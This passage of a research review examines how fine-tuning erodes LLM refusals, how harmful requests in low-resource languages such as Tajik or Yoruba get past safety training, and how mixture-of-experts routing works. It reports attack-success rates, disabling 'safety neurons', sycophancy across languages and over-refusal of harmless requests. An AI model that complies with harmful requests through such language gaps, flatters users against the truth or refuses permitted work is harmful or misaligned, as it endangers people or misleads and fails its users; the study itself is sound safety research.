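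The amount of damage varied widely too. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised the score from 1.24 to 3.42 for a small Qwen model and from 1.11 to 1.38 for a small Llama model. With LoRA, the Llama model's score was 1.10 after training on either mathematics or dialogue summaries, so neither did measurable harm.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the parameters of Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They measured movement along a "danger direction", the direction in which training on harmful answers moves the parameters. Most of this movement came early, when the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, although the movement had slowed. The late collapse fits the idea that safety loss curves sharply, but the early movement fits less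 well with Springer and colleagues' theory, which predicts a slow start that speeds up. This is not a direct test of the theory, because the two studies define their directions differently.

### Are the safety directions special?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked in five Llama and Qwen models for parameter directions that affect only safety. They took the main directions in which safety training had changed each model's parameters. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the resulting parameter change that lay along those directions.

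The directions increased the effect of both kinds of training compared with random directions. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful training. When the researchers removed them from a model trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. This is a problem for defences such as SafeLoRA, which try to protect safety by restricting changes to certain directions.

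Both studies could be right about where safety is located in the model. Safety may depend on a few sensitive directions that also matter for many other skills, and Springer and colleagues' first condition does not require the directions to be exclusive to safety. But this overlap would make their second condition less plausible, because the gradient of a new task that uses the same directions may point along them from the first step. The damage could then occur without curvature.

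Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping patterns of activity inside the models. This finding and the success of Cao and colleagues' probes can both be true, because two groups can vary along nearly all the same directions and still have different averages along one of them, which is enough for a probe to separate them.

### Keeping safety examples in the mix

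The closest evidence on training for safety and other tasks at the same time comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023). They mixed a small set of safety examples into the instruction data for a model that had received no safety training, and it became much safer. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites their work, a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to answer about 95% of harmful prompts safely. Models trained on too many safety examples began to refuse harmless requests.

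In other studies, researchers add safety examples when they fine-tune a model that is already safe. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data raised its harmful-answer rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples added to the data, the rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still well above the original.

The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, taken from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. They compared random examples with ones chosen by their method, DataRx, which selects harmful requests where the model's own answer is furthest from a refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over seven tasks.

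| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Task and random BeaverTails | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| Task and selected BeaverTails | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Task and random Aegis | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Task and selected Aegis | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

All three models were less safe when trained with random examples from BeaverTails than with no safety examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low-quality examples in that dataset. Part of DataRx's advantage may come from a simple filter that limits it to examples pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Adding safety examples usually changed task accuracy by no more than about two points, but over-refusal generally rose as the harmful-answer rate fell.

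Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger increase in over-refusal. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on coding, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Without safety examples, both models ended up less safe than they began, in all six possible task orders. The researchers then added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

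Training on these examples left Mistral's harmful-answer rate an average of 51.1 points below its original level, but over-refusal rose by 53.4 points. The model became more cautious about everything that looked harmful, even though 30% of the safety examples taught it to answer.

The researchers also tried distillation, training the model to match the original model's output scores on the same 500 examples. The harmful-answer rate ended 5.4 points below its original level, and over-refusal rose by only 5.1 points. Distillation therefore preserves existing behaviour well, including the original model's faults. Mistral answered many harmful requests before any of this training, and distillation did little to change that.

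Adding harmless examples to safety training can reduce over-refusal, but it can also increase harmful answers. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on safety examples refused 74–84% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks. Adding an equal number of such harmless requests to the training data reduced that to 30–51%. The harmful-answer rate on one test rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the safety examples were especially hard, and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were random. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports the best balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples aimed at over-refusal.

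The wording of the safety examples also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on statements of refusal. This held for every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

### When safety training lowers other scores

Safety training can also damage other skills. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training on refusals before any harmless fine-tuning. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 66.5% with 256 examples and to 63.1% with 10,000. Its score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, fell from 82.2% to 79.7% with 256 examples and to 72.5% with 10,000. Qwen2.5-7B lost only half a point on MMLU and about three points on ARC-Easy with 10,000 examples.

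These examples were all refusals, so the losses may be forgetting in the other direction, and mixing in general examples might have prevented them.

The order of training can matter even when both tasks involve refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they could not answer. When safety training came first, the later training on unanswerable questions substantially reduced general capability and the number of correct answers. The opposite order preserved both, and the models still learned the two kinds of refusal. The researchers suggest that a model that has just learned to refuse harmful requests may generalise too broadly when it next learns to decline questions.

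### Interference, forgetting or a shallow behaviour?

The loss of refusals looks more like forgetting than a lasting conflict between tasks. If refusing harmful requests and solving mathematics problems needed incompatible parameters, restoring one should noticeably harm the other. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a few well-chosen safety examples improved safety with little loss of task performance. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) also found that changing the weight given to different parts of each answer during training changes how much safety suffers, even when accuracy on the new task stays the same.

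The forgetting seems to be shallow. The model can usually still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a few examples are enough to restore refusals. Refusals can also survive large changes inside the model. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the internal state just before the answer moved considerably even in the versions that kept refusing. General instruction data may do more damage than mathematics because it teaches the model to start helping with any kind of request. The later training in these experiments was SFT. RL might do less harm, since it often disturbed other skills less in the experiments described earlier.

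Refusing harmful requests seems to conflict with answering harmless ones that resemble them. Training on more examples of one tends to make the model worse at the other, even when the training data includes both.

To separate these explanations, researchers could start with identical copies of a model that has had no safety training and treat them in four ways:

- train copy A on safety data only;
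- train copy B on the same safety data, then on another task;
- train copy C on both together, with the full amount of data for each;
- train copy D on safety data only, then change its parameters at random by as much as the second stage changed B's.

They would need to tune each copy carefully and measure over-refusal as well as harmful answers. If the tasks interfere, C should be worse than A. If B is worse than A but C is not, the cause is forgetting. D would show whether the content of the later training matters. If any change to the model disturbs the behaviour, D should be as bad as B.

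Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 10 examples, but a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from very few. A further test would show how much of B's safety training survives by comparing how many examples B and a copy with no safety training each need to reach A's level. If B needs as many as the copy, its earlier safety training has left nothing that helps it relearn.

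## Safety measurements across languages

A model can refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of this problem. In an early study from 2023, harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little text online, and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones.

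Small open models still have a large safety gap between languages. Published figures for the newest leading models show almost no gap, but those figures cover only widely spoken languages.

### How often models comply

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse. The rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures include confused or useless answers, so not all of the answers were harmful. In Belarusian, a stricter measure of successful attacks gave about 16%.

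In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of web text. High-resource languages each made up more than 1% of that text, and low-resource languages each made up less than 0.1%. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
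|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The same language can be much safer in one model than in another. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and Qwen 22.9%.

The newest figures for a leading model come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, the figure was 99.53%. Both figures combine results from Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

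In April 2026, Anthropic published separate results for these seven languages. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of harmless responses varied little, from 97.5% in Chinese to 98.1% in Hindi. The older Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 98.4% in English to 99.7% in Arabic. Opus 4.6 also refused 1.1% of harmless requests in Arabic, compared with 0.4% in English, so it may simply have been more cautious in Arabic. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety only as a change from the previous model. None of these results covers a low-resource language.

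Older proprietary models did much worse in a harder test by Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. Each harmful request came with a link to a web page, so the model had to decide whether to open the page and then what to answer. Multiplying the rate of opening the page by the rate of harmful answers afterwards gives the approximate percentage of requests that passed both stages:

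| Model | English | Chinese | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 21 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 45 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 36 | 37 |

Three of the four models were about twice as likely to fail in Chinese as in English. Chinese text is plentiful, so a shortage of text cannot explain the difference. The four models' average rate of opening pages for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95%, so the models were not just opening more pages of every kind.

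### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in six models and 38 languages. They gave each model two fixed replies to a prompt, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or refusing. They counted the model as sycophantic if it assigned the agreeing reply a higher average log probability per token.

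All six models were more sycophantic in five languages that instruction training hardly covers, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages. The difference was no smaller on safety-critical topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 19.8 points on those topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

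Weak comprehension could explain part of this. A model that understood neither reply would choose more or less at random, which would push its score towards 50%. But several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in these languages, which random choice would not produce. The wording of the replies might explain those scores, for example if the agreeing replies repeated more of the prompt and so were easier to predict.

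Training a model in a language seems to make it less sycophantic in that language. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M were about as sycophantic in the 14 middle-group languages, which include Hindi and Tamil, as in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the developers' work on those languages.

Leading models also behave differently across languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter article about research Anthropic published in July, reports that Claude defers to the user in Arabic and challenges assumptions more in English and Russian. Deferring to the user does not necessarily mean agreeing with something false.

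### The refusal signal inside the model

Subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a direction that researchers associate with refusal. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, calculated how much of the English direction reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

Retained signal = (English direction · other language's direction) ÷ squared length of the English direction

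Suppose the English direction is (4, 0) and the Hausa direction is (0.4, 3). Their inner product is 1.6 and the squared length of the English direction is 16, so Hausa retains 10% of the signal along the English direction. The model still separates harmful from harmless requests in Hausa, but mostly along a different direction.

The retained signal was below 10% for most combinations of language and model, and slightly negative for some. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

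Oppong and colleagues argue that the models encode the meaning of harmful requests without connecting it to refusal. They compared direct translations of requests with versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. Both shifted the model's internal state in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. This is only indirect evidence, because two similar sets of requests in one language could produce similar states even if the model did not recognise either as harmful.

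Aziz and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They derived a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored requests in other languages along it. In most languages, including some where the model seldom refused, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6, and that harmful requests average 10 in English and 5 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 2 and 1. The scores would still separate harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, but few harmful requests would score high enough for the model to refuse them.

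Experiments that change the model's internal state support this account. Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals by adding the harmfulness direction, although low-resource languages needed a larger addition. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

The two studies of the internal signal partly conflict. Oppong and colleagues found a slightly negative signal for Swahili in Qwen2.5, which would mean harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found that the signal performed far above chance even in the weakest languages. Their study used different requests from Oppong's, a direction drawn from ten languages instead of one, and layers where removing the direction had the largest effect on refusals. The choice of layer can matter a lot. Ivanova found that the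 Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer chosen for English, but better aligned several layers later.

### Four possible explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when developers add languages or safety examples:

| Explanation | If developers add other languages | If developers add safety examples in the weak language |
|---|---|---|
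| Languages compete for capacity | Refusals weaken, even if each language keeps its data | Refusals improve there, but weaken in English or elsewhere |
| Too little safety training in the language | Little change | Refusals improve quickly, at little cost to English |
| Weak comprehension | Related languages may help | Little lasting gain without more ordinary text in the language |
| Errors by automatic judges | Measured rates may change, but human ratings do not | Human ratings do not confirm the measured gap or improvement |

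LLM judges make more errors in some languages than in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes earlier findings that their judgments are least consistent in low-resource languages. But the amount of text available in a language is not the only factor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a test that several governments ran in ten languages, in which judges disagreed most with human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

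Other checks are more reassuring:

- Nawal and colleagues compared their judge's scores on a five-point scale with those of native speakers. The scores matched exactly for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi.
- *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reports an agreement of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
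- *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports agreement above 92% on average across ten languages.

Errors on this scale could account for a gap of a few points, but not for the largest gaps. If Qwen2.5-14B complied as rarely in Tajik as in English, the judge must have mislabeled more than 90% of the model's Tajik refusals as compliance. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of their judge's labels, and 92.5% were right. The judge mislabeled non-refusals as refusals more often than it missed real refusals, so correcting its errors would lower the refusal rates.

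A model that misunderstands a harmful request may fail to refuse it, but it may also be unable to give a harmful answer. Nawal and colleagues found that four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers less often outside English, and that the drop occurred mainly on requests the models failed to understand. When these models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of the harmless answers that the researchers audited were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the models cited language difficulties or gave unusable answers.

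*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) points to the same problem. On one set of adversarial prompts, non-English answers received lower harmfulness scores even when the model did not refuse. A limit on answer length contributed to this, since it cut off more answers in other scripts, which use more tokens.

A model's refusals can also seem to have little to do with whether a request is harmful. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, and in Amharic it refused about 5% of each. In these cases, the model seems to understand the requests very poorly, or its understanding seems to have very little effect on whether it refuses. This explanation is less convincing for Gemma in Swahili, which refused 86.2% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, or for proprietary models that gave more harmful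 answers in Chinese than in English.

Leading models now understand many low-resource languages well. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports capability scores for four Claude models that range from 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba and from 96.6% to 99.4% in Hindi. If the best of these models turn out to be much less safe in Yoruba, weak comprehension is unlikely to be the reason.

### What happens when developers add safety training

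If a language lacks safety training, a small amount should help. Aziz and colleagues tested a similar idea without changing the model's parameters. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal states, adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier judged a request harmful, the system strengthened the harmfulness direction in those states. Otherwise, it removed that direction.

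Averaged over three models and six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. General knowledge scores did not fall. Since so few examples helped this much, the models must already have held much of the information they needed. The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of them came from the classifier missing a harmful request. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier was right and the system had strengthened the signal.

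Training the model itself can help more. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal values that responded more strongly to harmful requests in every language they used for the search. These "safety neurons" made up 0.12% of the values they examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching them off raised the average rate of successful attacks from 16% to 69% in Qwen and from 27% to 72% in Llama. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen values changed the rate by less than three percentage points.

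They then gave models further safety training that could change only the outputs of these neurons. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on a multilingual test.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Gemma-2-9B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 11.7 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Korean | 30.5 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Bengali | 65.7 | 11.4 | 19.1 | 5.4 |

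English became safer along with the other languages, so Bengali did not improve at the expense of English. In Llama, the choice of neurons was probably not the main reason for the improvement, because another method designed for several languages reached an average of 5.1%, compared with 4.4% for this one. A standard safety training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers made Gemma less safe in Bengali, raising its rate from 19.1% to 23.8%, and left its English rate unchanged.

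*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also trained pathways shared between languages, and over-refusal stayed about as low as in the original model. Training only on high-resource languages consistently worked less well than including lower-resource ones too.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) offers a cleaner test of English-only safety training. Xie and colleagues took 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models whose refusals had already been removed and retrained them to refuse in 12 languages. They report that refusals spread more broadly across languages after multilingual training than after training in English alone.

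These results mostly fit the explanation that the models had too little safety training. They do not rule out capacity competition, because a model may improve in every language at once and still perform worse than separate models could.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning safe models on a new or invented language weakened their safety, even though the data was harmless. But the models had already been trained for safety before this fine-tuning, so they may have forgotten some of their safety training.

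### How much of the gap is harm from breadth?

None of these studies includes a baseline trained on Tajik alone, with the same Tajik text and safety examples, so the gap between English and Tajik does not measure negative transfer.

A model trained only on Tajik would probably do worse than Qwen2.5-14B. It would have little text to learn from and, in practice, hardly any safety examples, so the few refusals that Qwen2.5-14B gives in Tajik probably come from its training in other languages. If so, the gap exists because too little of that training transfers to Tajik, not because the other languages do harm.

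Training on many languages at once could still contribute to weaker safety in some of them. Shah and colleagues found that sycophancy was higher in languages where a model needs more tokens per word, and languages compete for places in a fixed vocabulary. But languages with few places also tend to have little text and little safety training, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these matters. Comparing model sizes doesn't settle the question either. Qwen2.5-14B refused 38.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and the 7-billion-parameter version refused 43.5%, but these figures come from two studies that used different judges, and the smaller model also refused many harmless requests.

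Harm from training on many languages would be easiest to measure in English, because an English-only model could have plenty of text and safety examples. The results so far show no sign that multilingual safety training makes models less safe in English, although an English-only model might be even safer.

Whatever the cause, a model that complies with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik is unsafe for Tajik speakers and for anyone else who can write to it in Tajik. A developer could easily miss this in an overall score. If 99% of harmful requests were in English and 1% in Tajik, Ivanova's rates would give an average compliance rate of 5.8%, less than one percentage point above the rate for English alone.

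## Trials of routing

If tasks interfere because they share parameters, a developer can route them through different parameters. Routing can happen inside a model, where a mixture of experts selects sub-networks for each token, or between whole models, where a router selects the model that answers each request. Mixtures of experts lose less performance than ordinary models when developers add languages. But they also store more parameters, and experiments so far don't show that the benefit comes from separating the tasks. In a recent test of routing between specialists, the router beat the best single model only slightly, and only under a strict standard of reliability.

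### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture of experts replaces it with several such networks, called experts, and a small router. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe the steps for each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's internal state by a learned matrix, which gives each expert a score.
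2. The layer keeps only the few experts with the highest scores.
3. A function called softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the layer uses the top two. The weights are 0.73 for the first expert and 0.27 for the second. The other two experts do not process this token and are not updated from it.

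Without further measures, the router can come to rely on a single expert. This happened within 100 training steps when Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained a small model on simple stories. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, give a common version:

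Load-balancing loss = number of experts × sum over experts of (average router probability × share of tokens received)

With four equally used experts, this loss is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert receives every token with certainty, it is 4. Training adds a small multiple of this loss to the ordinary one, which encourages even use of the experts but does not match experts to tasks.

The size of a mixture of experts can be measured by its total number of parameters or by the number active for each token. Wael's final model had four experts in each layer and used two of them per token. The table gives its parameters in millions.

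| | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Experts | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Whole model | 21.1 | 14.8 |

Computation depends mainly on the number of active parameters, those the model uses for a given token, while memory depends on the total number. An ordinary model, which researchers call dense, uses all its parameters for every token.

### Do languages and tasks use different experts?

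*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models use largely separate experts for languages with a lot of training text and languages with little. *RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models use many of the same experts for a given task in different languages.

Both studies measured overlap by dividing the number of experts in both of two sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of 128 that share 39 experts have an overlap of 39 ÷ 217 = 0.18. Otherwise the measurements differ in almost every respect:

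| | Zheng and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
| Layers | All 48 together | Middle layers, one at a time |
| Experts compared | The 128 used most | The 8 per layer whose use rises most on the task, compared with general text |
| Same task, different languages | 0.181 between high- and low-resource languages | 0.458 among English, Chinese and Spanish |
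| Same language, different tasks | 0.77 in Swahili, 0.67 in Bengali | 0.054 in English |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.011 | 0.071 |

Deng and colleagues found about 8.4 times as much overlap between languages as between tasks, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' results the language matters more than the task. The choice of experts probably explains much of this difference. An expert that handles Bengali grammar is used heavily whenever the model processes Bengali, so it counts among the most used experts for any Bengali task. It would not count as a task expert, because its use hardly rises when the model switches from general text to mathematics. Deng and colleagues also compared only languages with plenty of text.

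An overlap of 0.181 is 16 times the chance level, so "isolation" is a strong word for it. English and Chinese, both high-resource languages, had an overlap of only 0.243, while Spanish and French reached 0.741. The separation also varied by depth. Bengali's overlap with English was 0.12 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.05 in the late layers.

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared routing in four models and found a similar pattern, though it was less clear in some of them. Routing differed most between languages in the first and last layers. Within English, routing for medical and mathematical text differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers, but this pattern was weaker. Early and late layers therefore seem to handle the language, and middle layers more of the task.

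Chen and colleagues found support for this by disabling experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that mostly served one language. Disabling the Swahili experts in the early layers cut the model's Swahili mathematics score from 54.8% to 6.8%. The score fell only to 48.0% when they were disabled in the middle layers, and to 20.4% in the late layers. French scores did not fall in any of the three tests, so languages with more training text seem to depend less on experts of their own.

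### Does separating tasks help?

Separate experts can prevent gradient conflict within the experts themselves. If French tokens never use an expert, training on French gives that expert a gradient of zero. Zheng and colleagues prove that if training changes only experts that a language never uses, the model's outputs in that language stay exactly the same. In ordinary joint training, however, every language also changes the router, the embeddings and the attention layers, so conflict can still arise there.

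Zheng and colleagues used this idea to improve Bengali in Qwen3-30B-A3B by training only 128 selected experts. The model's question-answering score in Bengali rose from 51.5 to 54.2, and its average over nine languages rose slightly. But training 128 random experts raised the Bengali score to 53.5, so selection added only 0.7 points, measured in a single run. Selection mattered more on a mathematics test that was not part of the training, where the Bengali score rose from 46% to 55% with selected experts and to 49% with random ones.

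Weaker languages may benefit from more sharing instead. Bandarkar and colleagues found that a model usually understands a language better if its middle-layer routing in that language resembles its routing in English. When they pushed the router towards the experts used for the same task in English, scores in other languages typically rose by 1–2%. Deng and colleagues trained models to route this way, using examples that the model had solved in English but not in the other language. Across three models, three tasks and six languages, their method scored 2.4 points higher on average than ordinary fine-tuning, with better results in 53 of the 54 combinations and a tie in the other. Giving each language its own experts would lose this transfer.

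Nandakumar and colleagues tested forced separation directly. They trained one-layer models on up to 50 tasks, each consisting of facts of one type, such as which country a city is in. Each token went to a single expert. They compared training with the ordinary loss alone, with that loss plus load balancing, and with that loss plus a task-routing loss. The task-routing loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the router's probability for the expert assigned to the task. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

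With the task-routing loss, most tokens from each task went to its assigned expert, while the other two losses spread tasks across experts without a clear pattern. Accuracy was about the same under all three, with at most a slight advantage for task routing when there were more experts. If the tasks had been interfering badly inside the experts, separating them should have helped more. The tasks may have been too easy to combine, since they were all fact recall. The experiment also had no single-task baselines to show whether the tasks interfered at all.

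Nandakumar and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model can have a separate expert for each task, with each expert's size depending only on that task's facts and sentence patterns. The theorem does not establish that training will produce such a model.

### Comparisons with dense models

The best evidence that mixtures of experts reduce interference comes from Dag and colleagues. The loss penalty of going from 12 languages to 200 fell from 0.080 to 0.065 with four experts, 0.032 with 16 and 0.0135 with 32. The models had the same number of active parameters, but those with experts had far more in total. Raising the number of active parameters also reduced the penalty, so extra capacity alone could explain both results.

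The benefit was also smaller on text from other sources. With 32 experts, the penalty fell by 22–57% on one collection of translated texts and by 20–62% on another, compared with 83% on the original validation text. On two reasoning benchmarks, experts improved accuracy less with 200 languages than with 12.

One part of the study does limit total parameters, to 400 million. Within that limit, the best choice at low compute was a model with 93 million active parameters and 16 experts. At higher compute, it was one with 190 million active parameters and four experts. The switch came at 1.6 times as much compute with 200 languages as with 12, so having many experts remains the better choice up to a higher level of compute when there are more languages. But both options were mixtures of experts, so this doesn't show that either would beat a dense model of the same total size.

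Studies that match total size more directly did not look at interference between tasks, but they show that the result depends on which parameter count is matched. Wael's mixture of experts reached a loss of 1.579, compared with 1.655 for a dense model with the same number of active parameters and 1.561 for one with the same total. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the same ranking for models with up to 85 million parameters: the mixture did better than a dense model with equal active parameters but worse than one with equal total parameters, which uses more computation per token.

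Larger models can reverse this result. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with about 2 billion total parameters and the same training compute. A mixture of experts that used 20% of its parameters per token slightly outperformed the dense model. Because it needed less compute per token, it could train on 4.6 times as many tokens. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the advantage remained when training repeated a smaller dataset instead of adding new text. However, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse on knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give.

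*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit to repeated data more than dense models do, which matters for languages and tasks with little data. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixtures of experts with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models when trained on 200 million tokens, but better when trained on 4 billion.

It is also unclear how much added capacity contributes to gains in adapting existing models to several languages. *Group then Scale* (2025) gave groups of similar languages their own experts and outperformed a dense model that had received further training, but it added parameters and took more compute to train. *Mix-MoE* (2026) tested translation with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the dense model first on single-language text and then on translations often gave worse results than training on translations alone,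 and for some languages worse than no further training. The version with experts beat all the baselines, which were versions of the original dense model. The paper attributes this to less interference, but added capacity may explain some of the gain.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a dense model and a mixture of experts with the same total number of parameters on many tasks, then comparing each with models of the same architecture trained on one task each. If routing reduces interference, the mixture of experts should fall less far below its single-task baselines than the dense model does.

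### Routing between specialists

A developer can also keep specialists as separate models and choose one for each request. This avoids distilling them into one model, but the developer has to store and run them all. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) tested this with versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that answers mathematics questions about images.

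The trials measured reliability coverage, the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability. At a 70% threshold, a problem counts only if the model would solve it in at least 70% of attempts.

Choosing the best model for each problem from test results exaggerates how much a perfect router could gain. If two models are equally good at a problem, one will often do better by luck in 16 attempts, and the estimate counts that luck as a gain from routing. Cakiroglu and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the results among the models within each problem. For five models that differed only in random seed, a perfect router appeared to add 11.3 points of coverage at a threshold of 10% before shuffling and 9.6 points after.

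They then used RL to train one specialist on geometry problems and another on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. After 500 steps, the geometry model had the higher average score on both datasets, so a router had little to gain from using the other model. After 1,500 steps on more data, each model was better on its own dataset. The geometry model scored 45.2% on geometry, compared with 38.8% for the other model, and 64.4% on the broader set, compared with 67.8%.

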